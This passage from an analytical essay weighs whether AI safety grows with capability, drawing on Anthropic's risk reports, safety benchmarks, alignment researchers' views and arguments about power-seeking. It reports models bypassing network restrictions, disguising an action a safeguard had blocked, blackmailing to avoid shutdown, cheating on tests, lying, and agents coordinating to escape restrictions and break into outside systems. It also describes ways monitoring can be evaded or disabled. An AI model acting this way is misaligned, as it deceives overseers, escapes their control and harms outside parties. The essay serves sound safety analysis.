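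Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. During training, for example, it sometimes got past network restrictions to download data that would shorten a task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only for the task.

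The formula has no term for motive, and the researchers lost their evaluations whatever the model's motive was. But motive matters for predicting what will happen next, because the final version's better record would be much less reassuring if the model had a hidden goal.

### Anthropic's estimate of the risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the system card, considers a much narrower kind of harm than lost evaluations. It examines whether a model's misaligned actions inside a powerful organisation could make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting safety research, and it excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Such harm occurs only if the model attempts a harmful action and succeeds, so the rate in the formula is itself a product of how often the model tries and how often safeguards fail to stop it.

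Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gives a broader analysis, covering Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic calculates the risk from each kind of misalignment by multiplying the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

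The probability is high for *known* misalignment, the kinds Anthropic has reason to think its models have because it has watched them misbehave. Its conclusion that the expected harm is low therefore depends on the other two factors. It argues that the misbehaviour so far has served the assigned task, has not been systematic and has not come close to catastrophe. It also argues that a model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt early enough for staff to respond.

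Both arguments have weaknesses. As thezvi points out, harm can be incidental, so a model that is only trying to finish its task is not necessarily safe. The argument from repeated attempts also assumes that a dangerous attempt would look different from the misbehaviour Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Otherwise staff might see it and not realise it was serious.

Anthropic admits that it may have underestimated its models' *covert capabilities*, meaning their ability to evade oversight undetected. If it has, many of its other claims would fail. It also acknowledges that capabilities and inclinations could change suddenly as models grow. It says its monitoring misses some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are simple ways to disable it. According to thezvi, automated filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases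 they also discarded most of the genuine ones. Staff then examine about 50 sessions a week by hand.

The overall rating nevertheless moved only one step in 2026, from "very low" to "low":

| Month | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
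| August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, including some in which its own models broke into outside systems. It had not measured an increase in harm. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and it retrospectively raised the February rating to "low" as well. After that revision, the ratings no longer show risk rising from one model to the next.

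The labels are also imprecise. Anthropic (2026) first gave the June rating as "low" in its summary, then corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. Thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates the levels and would lean towards "medium".

### What people can control

People have some control over every term in the formula, so capability alone does not determine the harm. They can limit severity by restricting an agent's affordances.

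A capable model may find a way round such restrictions, but the evidence from Mythos Preview is partly reassuring. Anthropic reports that an early version was very good at escaping closed environments with known flaws or configuration errors, but found no new way out of one that testers had configured properly and kept up to date. The restrictions therefore hold if people set them up correctly, which they don't always do. In the tests that led to Anthropic's break-ins, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before the company noticed, according to thezvi. Anthropic writes in its risk update that it cannot rely on limited affordances alone to rule out any of the dangers it considered.

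Developers also choose how widely their models are used. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, mainly because criminals could misuse its hacking skills. It urged the partners not to use the model where a reckless action could be hard to reverse. But by June, Anthropic had made a later model, Fable 5, generally available, and it acknowledged that this created new ways for harm to arise.

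A company can keep a model private and still use it heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 but uses it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Much of the danger described in Anthropic's risk reports comes from this kind of internal use.

Developers can also add safeguards that don't depend on the model's own inclinations. An automatic safeguard in Anthropic's coding tool stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate but then tried to disguise the same action, and the safeguard stopped it again. Anthropic expects the safeguard to reduce such risks substantially but not to eliminate them.

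How much a safeguard helps depends on which acts it stops. In the invented example, a safeguard that blocked 90% of all harmful acts, cheap and expensive alike, would reduce the expected harm from $250,000 to $25,000, well below the older model's level. If it blocked 90% of the $100 mishaps but missed the database deletion, the expected harm would still be about $205,000. Verma and Tkeshelashvili want oversight to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may continue. This would help with rare failures that testing misses, if someone can intervene before the damage is permanent.

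The strongest objection to all these remedies is that they make agents less useful, which gives people a reason to relax them. An agent that has to ask permission for every step saves less time, and one without access to the live system cannot repair it. Because Mythos Preview was reliable, Anthropic's staff used it broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. In its risk update, Anthropic predicts that if models were as capable as its human researchers, organisations would routinely give them major technical work with very little oversight.

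If so, the three terms in the formula are not independent, because a lower rate of harmful acts is a reason to give a model more work and more access. But a company that understands the risks and bears all the losses will grant more access only if it expects to gain more than it loses. The argument is strongest where those conditions fail. The company may not bear the losses, as when its agent damages someone else's system. It may also misjudge the risk, because it bases its trust in an agent on ordinary use, and a thousand successful tasks provide almost no evidence about a disaster that happens once in five million.

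## The case that safety can grow with capability

People who expect safety to keep up accept that a more capable agent can do more damage and that its users will give it more work. They think its harmful acts can become rare fast enough to outweigh both, because capability also gives developers better methods for making a system safe. Few of them expect this to happen unless developers use those methods.

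Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an early version of the case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argued that developers have far more control over a neural network than anyone has over a person, because developers can inspect and adjust every part of the network. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering", as quoted in a critical response, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope also disputes the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI suddenly gains abilities across many domains and stops acting on human values, in a related essay described in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. That essay won a $50,000 prize from the funder Open Philanthropy in September 2023.

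Because agents could do very little in 2023, much of this argument was then a forecast. Both optimists and their critics can now cite results.

### A better model needs less spelling out

The user with the full disk never mentioned her photographs, but a person helping her would still have left them alone. Belrose and Pope expected language models to learn this common-sense morality early in training, because human writing is full of it. If they are right, the model can fill in what the objective leaves out, and designers can avoid the problem that Marklund and colleagues described.

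Some test results fit this view. *SafeRBench* (2025), which examines how reasoning models handle harmful requests, found that larger models generally showed more awareness of safety, and that models better at inferring a user's intent gave safer answers. *LPS-Bench* (2026) is closer to the disk example because it tests agents on long computer tasks, some with an ordinary user and some with a hostile one. Models better at following instructions generally planned more safely, but the trend was clearest among proprietary models, whose safety training may explain part of it.

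But a model can understand a limit and cross it anyway. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could list the rules it had broken. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities and compares this with how highly people rate them in general use. The correlation between these ratings and safety was about 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best-rated models and also among the most inclined to do harm.

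More recent models show a similar gap. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well 15 models apply human rights to the circumstances of particular people. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score, by 0.54 points, but also the widest gap between its scores for capability and for avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on safety. The benchmark scores answers rather than actions on a computer, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents, but they do count against the idea that better understanding is enough to make a model safe.

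### When a safety score measures capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how strongly scores on safety benchmarks in general rise with capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This score is the *first principal component* of the results, the weighted combination that differs most between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

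| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | +79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | +33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −31% |
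| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that is useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests agreed with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top three rows look much like more capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They used the term *safetywashing* for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

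An optimist can read the same result as good news, and the paper gives some support for this. Ren and colleagues write that if a benchmark really measures a safety property and its scores rise with capability, more capable models will probably improve on that property, and safety researchers might do better to work on something else. On this reading, capability gains are on course to solve about half of the problem.

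The reading fails if the benchmark does not measure safety. Ren and colleagues give the example of *calibration*, how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better, so the first seems better calibrated when it only answers more questions correctly. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

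ETHICS may be similarly flawed as a test of conduct, since a model can score well by recognising what is right, whether or not it would act accordingly. In the same group of models, sycophancy increased with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability while scores on tests of inclination may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. They also note that risk can rise even as truthfulness improves, because more capable models know more that is useful for building weapons.

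These correlations cannot settle the question for either side. They do not separate the effect of capability from that of the safety training that came with it. They also compare how models rank rather than how much their scores differ, and MACHIAVELLI scores, for instance, hardly varied between models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the tests involve answering questions.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, brought the comparison closer to agents, with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more were better at telling safe records of an agent's work from unsafe ones (a correlation of +0.71). But in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models behaved worse (−0.44 across 21 models). That correlation shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues enlarged the group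 to 40, which weakens its support for the pessimists' view. An apparent trade-off between two of their safety benchmarks also disappeared, going from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. With so few models, a trend in either direction can appear by chance.

### Training can add restraint along with skill

Even if understanding doesn't bring restraint by itself, developers can train for it. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes this case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), drawing on the company's experience in 2025. Developers were then greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and one fear was that this would produce agents that deceived people while pursuing goals of their own. Early results seemed to bear this out. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and that most such models would blackmail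 people to avoid being discontinued. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

A series of automated audits changed his mind. In these audits, one model receives a scenario, such as a threat of shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model judges the resulting conversation. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Simple remedies reduced the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour to essentially zero. Anthropic added examples of good conduct, some new training prompts and artificial data for scoring responses.

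The models may have learned to recognise audits, but Leike thinks this played a small part. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, the model became less aware and less misaligned.

Other work suggests that targeted training matters more than size. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability considerably more than general scaling would predict. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that discussions of AI in a model's pretraining text contributed to misalignment, so developers may be able to intervene before fine-tuning.

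All this supports the view that safety can grow with capability, but not that it will, because the restraint came from people who set out to produce it. Leike notes that an equally smart but evil version of Claude would be just as easy to train.

How far the restraint carries over to new situations also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the agents kept to one limit by not manipulating people to get what they wanted, but crossed others, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in different settings. He thinks rewarding good conduct works very well on average but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. Starting from a model that has absorbed good values from human writing has a different weakness. Enough training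 on very hard objectives can teach the model to bend its decent-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal.

Anthropic's record fits this too. Its models' blackmail rate had been near zero since September 2025, but the agent that acted recklessly at PocketOS ran on a later Claude model, so the drop in blackmail did not mean that recklessness had been fixed.

### Developers can correct failures while they are small

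The blackmail case also gives a more general reason for optimism. The behaviour appeared in tests, and Anthropic removed it before it harmed anyone. If dangerous tendencies usually appear in weak models first, developers can study and correct them one at a time. Belrose and Pope relied on this ability to penalise bad behaviour and retrain.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, has worked out how such a process might reach more dangerous systems. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "safe input" if the AI could not successfully go rogue in it, and a "dangerous input" if it could. His proposal has four steps:

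1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour to mislead the people testing it.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe input to another, until there is good reason to trust it on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Much of the hope depends on the third step. Psychologists can run few controlled experiments on people, and those are slow and expensive. An AI developer can run a model through a huge range of situations, change one detail at a time, retrain the model and repeat the process at computer speed. Carlsmith thinks that this could produce a real science of AI behaviour, and that researchers may soon test AIs far more thoroughly than anyone tests the people we trust most.

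Carlsmith doesn't call the proposal a solution, and he states the main objection himself. Nobody can safely test what an AI does when it could succeed in taking control, which is the behaviour that matters most. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues more bluntly, in reply to Belrose and Pope, that anyone who gets this wrong dies and cannot retrain. Carlsmith answers that we sometimes trust untested behaviour with good reason. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. He adds, though, that greater capability makes the problem harder. An AI that can break out of most computer systems has dangerous options in more situations, so fewer situations are safe to test.

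Correction also works only on failures that someone sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 bad tendencies, audits can detect 80 of them, and developers remove 76 of those 80. The audits then show a 95% improvement, from 80 to 4, while the true improvement is 76%, from 100 to 24. The audits cannot detect 20 of the 24 tendencies that remain. As developers remove more of the tendencies that audits can detect, the audits cover a smaller share of those that are left.

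The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for each side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, became much more active online in June, and started breaking into other companies in July. Lesser failures therefore came first, as optimists would expect. But whatever OpenAI did about them failed to prevent the break-ins, and the public learned the full extent only in August. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees the incident as more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. That would make it easier to correct with ordinary engineering, but it would also mean that developers can overlook ordinary engineering problems for months.

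### AI can help with the safety research

Leike admits that current methods may fail on systems whose actions people can no longer follow. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved. But he thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could read and check its work, since it would be at a human level and in their own field. That AI could then work on the hard problem.

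He thinks Anthropic is close. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code, running its standard experiments and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Pachocki likewise wants OpenAI to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. He notes that advances in safety have often come from general progress. For example, developers could not monitor a model's chain of thought until reasoning models existed.

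People were still closely involved in agents' work in September. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. Leike's hope that people can check the work was therefore still realistic for many tasks, but each intervention also means that the agent could not manage alone at that point.

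But an assistant in safety research may share the fault it is supposed to find. A reader commenting on Leike's essay argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field relying on one model, or a few similar ones, loses that protection. If each reviewer misses one flaw in ten, three reviewers with unrelated blind spots would all miss the same flaw only once in a thousand times, while three copies of a model with the same blind spot would still miss one in ten. The reader adds that nobody can separately check all the small judgements made throughout research, from what to plot to which results look interesting.

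Leike suggests running many experiments and having models replicate the most interesting results. Replication would catch accidents, but not necessarily a mistake that every copy of the model makes.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, calls it perhaps the best news in AI safety that models show no very significant scheming or collusion, because developers can then use models to monitor one another. He added that people needed to keep checking whether this stayed true. A few months later, OpenAI's agents were coordinating to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. Developers can no longer assume that a model assigned to monitor such agents would stay independent of them, although this coordination does not prove that a monitor would have joined in.

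Human reviewers are also losing some of their ability to see how models reason. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' chains of thought, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating what they do write.

People who expect to depend on AI for the answer are not necessarily confident. Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in November that he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AIs will find the solution.

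### Customers will not pay for agents that wreck things

The last argument depends on commercial pressure. A company whose agent deletes its files will switch to a competitor's agent, so developers who want to sell agents have to make them careful. Users who lost files to GPT-5.6 complained in public, and OpenAI had to explain itself. If the market works like this, developers will invest in safety without being persuaded, because it helps them sell agents.

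Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, comes close to this view. In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, he called for safety techniques to become competitive advantages. This is more a goal for researchers than a prediction that the market will bring this about on its own.

Customers reward an agent for avoiding damage only if they would have to pay for that damage. Suppose an agent saves a company $1,000 a month but does, on average, $50 of damage to the company and $2,000 to outsiders. A safer agent does the same $50 of damage to the company and none to outsiders, but saves only $900. The company gains $950 from the first agent and $850 from the second, so it picks the first, unless the law requires it to count the damage to outsiders or it does so on moral grounds. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the tests that led to the break-in, so it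 could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful agent.

Ren and colleagues list a related criticism among the alignment arguments they consider unreliable without measurement. The criticism is that much of what developers call alignment is "business alignment", which means satisfying preferences about code and summaries. An agent can get better at this without becoming more careful about other people. Competition also does nothing about customers who want a less careful system. *AI in 2025*, the text version of Gleave's remarks, points out that bad actors seek out the most vulnerable models, so for many risks the world is only as safe as the least safe model.

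### Where optimists stood after the summer of 2026

Leike's position had moved a long way by January, when he called himself more optimistic about alignment than ever, and he does not appear to have withdrawn that view since. Others also became more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left safety work and that David Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the risk.

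Pachocki's September essay is the most informative statement since the incidents, because he accepts part of the optimistic case but rejects the conclusion people often draw from it. He reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but fears that alignment may not outpace intelligence by enough. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

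Before the summer, Barak had reached a similar judgement, writing that more capable models were also more aligned by several measures, but that the improvement did not match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work is 10–20% done and not on course to finish in time. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has also been more positive about current models than about the overall risk from AI. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered most current models pretty well aligned. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that by September Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

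The claim that newer models behave better is now fairly common, even among people who are very worried. Optimists differ in expecting behaviour to improve fast enough that total harm from misbehaviour falls, or at least stays small, as people give agents more work and wider access. In Anthropic's mountaineering comparison, harmful acts can become rarer while total harm rises. If the argument from fixed goals is right, a system will behave well only until it can resist correction, so a good record so far would be weak evidence about later behaviour. Someone who rejects the goal-pursuit picture altogether has no particular reason to expect behaviour to improve or worsen with capability.

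The optimists' proposed mechanisms also lead to narrower predictions. If better understanding protects people, a stronger model with the same tools and safety training should avoid harming more of the things its instructions don't mention. If the protection comes from safety training, the stronger model's advantage should shrink or disappear when developers put no extra work into that training. And if failures appear early and on a small scale, a disaster should never be the first evidence of any kind of misconduct.

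## The case that the goal-pursuit picture is mistaken

Pessimists and most optimists both picture the danger as a capable agent that pushes its goal too far, but they disagree about whether developers can prevent it. Sceptics doubt this picture. Some philosophers argue that goals give an AI far less reason to seek power than the classical argument assumes. Some researchers expect advanced systems to fail erratically, without any consistent aim, and others think the main danger lies in the institutions that build and use AI. If any of these sceptics is right, developers who focus on giving AI the right goal may be working on the wrong problem.

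### Wanting power and seizing it

Power would help almost anyone achieve their goals, but most people make little effort to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as money or power, would help agents with many different goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
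- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: many are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

The forecast of catastrophe depends on the last claim, which Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't establish. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

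Whether it makes sense to seek power also depends on what an agent must give up to get it. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stockpile resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

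An agent that pursues one goal at all costs has no scruples, so Thorstad needs a reason to think that real systems will have some. He accepts that developers will sometimes reward the wrong thing, that systems will sometimes learn unintended goals, and that some of these faults will go undetected. But misalignment can be as minor as slightly overvaluing green tea. To be catastrophic, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. Thorstad knows of no system that has learned a goal that bad, and many well-known failures involved very simple systems.

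Thorstad also thinks language models understand people too well to take a badly worded goal literally. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer cures. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and said its aim would be to end suffering. But recognising a moral objection in a chat is much easier than acting on it several hours into a difficult task.

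In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) challenges a different step in the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the inference from strange values to disaster. He argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

Even if these arguments are correct, AI systems could still cause plenty of side effects. Thorstad admits that he sometimes compromises his scruples, and an agent can destroy a company's records without trying to take over the world.

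### What a count of possible goals can prove

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize power-seeking mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world, each with a reward. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how often each action is best.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to a single final state, or stay on and settle in one of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. The shutdown state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so a patient agent prefers to stay on in the other 18. In this sense, "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

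Thorstad has three objections. One is that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity, and only the conjecture connects them.

Another argument uses a thought experiment in which developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, the highest of the twelve rewards falls in one of them in three-quarters of the shufflings, so most agents should now choose to go to Dreamland. Either developers have an easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat the nine states as practically the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

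Thorstad also objects that we learn little about which values an agent is likely to have by shuffling them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would make most shufflings favour a crime, but would not make him any more likely to commit one.

This last objection is the most damaging, because training does not assign values at random. However, it only removes one argument for expecting AI to resist shutdown, the one based on counting. Training often rewards finished tasks, and an agent that has been switched off can't finish any, so an agent could still learn to avoid shutdown.

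### What an agent with random desires would do

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random. In his model, every way the world could turn out has a desirability score, drawn independently of the others. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. This is true even if one brings it more resources, because it may dislike the world in which it has them.

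With more than two options or several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases, which are easiest to see if all the scores come from the same bell curve:

- **Leaving less to chance.** The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, and averages tend to fall near the middle. A predictable action is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one illustration with three actions, the agent chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.
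- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them and certainly end up with A. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, and changing them gives it only one. The best of these three outcomes is equally likely to be any of them, so it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.
- **Having more choices later.** If five prizes come up one at a time and the agent can take only one, it lets the first go four times out of five.

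An agent can prefer having more choices without having a survival instinct. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will probably play, because most possible plans start with playing. It is also unclear whether wiping out humanity would leave an agent with more choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions.

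Gallow concedes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth". An agent that wants to keep its desires may resist being shut down by people who intend to change them. But a bias can make an outcome more likely and still leave it improbable. For example, someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies even that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. This may be right about rationality in general, but an agent could still care now whether the future goes well by its present values, as many people do. It would then have a reason to prevent its goals from changing.

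The main limitation of Gallow's result is that nobody builds agents with random desires. He thinks it is reasonable to expect a system trained for a task to want to do it, and he calls for empirical research, which could support either side. Trained systems probably care more about people than systems with random desires would, but developers also train them on long, difficult tasks where computing power and access are useful.

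Arepo (2026) goes further than either philosopher in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo, who disclaims expertise, argues that the thesis may be too vague to have predicted anything about the real world, and that its best interpretation describes AI behaviour poorly. Arepo also criticises how people have applied the thesis to the Hugging Face attack, and warns that too much attention to takeover scenarios could encourage nationalism and conflict.

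The complaint about vagueness is fair for many informal versions of the thesis. But calling it "incoherent" seems too strong, because Gallow stated it precisely enough to prove that only part of it holds. His work better supports the conclusion that the thesis is weaker than its reputation suggests.

### Failure without a consistent aim

The philosophers mostly grant that an advanced AI would pursue goals competently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) question this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asking whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time.

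To find out, they give a model the same task repeatedly and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and *variance* is how much its behaviour changes between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose two coding agents repeatedly attempt the same job, which has 100 tests. Each agent fails 10% of the tests on average, but one always fails the same ten while the other fails each test one time in ten. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives:

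| | Always fails the same ten tests | Fails each test one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks this way and used a related formula for multiple-choice questions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks covered science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

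| What changed | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Questions that needed longer reasoning or more actions | Rose across all the tasks and leading models tested |
| Longer than usual attempts at the same question | Rose, although accuracy was similar |
| A larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Larger Qwen3 models on easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
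| Larger models imitating the step-by-step program | Rose |
| Averaging several answers | Fell |

The larger models made fewer errors overall, even where a greater share of those errors was inconsistent. In the step-by-step task, increasing a model's size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps.

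"The Hot Mess of AI" predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Erratic behaviour would still produce side effects. An agent may be unable to undo a harmful action, and averaging several answers to reduce errors doesn't help once it has deleted a file.

### What the experiments leave open

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper switches between this technical meaning of incoherence and the ordinary one. An agent's behaviour can vary between attempts and still be purposeful within each one. Suppose an agent breaks into another computer in one attempt out of ten, each time carefully and for a clear purpose. By the calculation above, its error is 90% incoherent, although nothing about the break-ins is confused.

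The link with reasoning length is also hard to interpret, because models reason for longer about harder questions. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question partly controls for difficulty, but a model may reason for longer because an attempt is already going badly, so the extra reasoning may not cause the failure. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle Hägele and colleagues' conclusion. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and remedies.

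We can infer even less from these results about agents that work for many hours. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, and the longest realistic tasks they used were individual software repairs. Their measure requires a known right answer, which open-ended work usually lacks. Agents must also avoid or repair most of their mistakes to finish long tasks regularly. An agent that made an unrecoverable mistake at one step in a hundred would finish a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. The failures that remain in more reliable agents could still be erratic.

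Hägele and colleagues make a larger concession about badly chosen objectives. They believe their own tasks rewarded the right thing, but they worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error towards zero. This worry is close to the argument from fixed goals, and it leads them to give more priority to research on reward hacking and misspecified goals.

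Incoherence may also be temporary. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that both an agent and the people who build it have incentives to remove inconsistencies that waste effort. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) thinks current systems are already somewhat misaligned, and that much of what stops them from scheming is their poor reasoning about conceptual problems, which no experiment or proof can settle. He thinks making AI better at such reasoning would bring coherent, misaligned agents sooner.

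### Dangerous steps in a hopeless plan

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, combines parts of both pictures. He argues that an AI may seek power, and carry out dangerous steps very well, as part of a plan that has no realistic chance of success.

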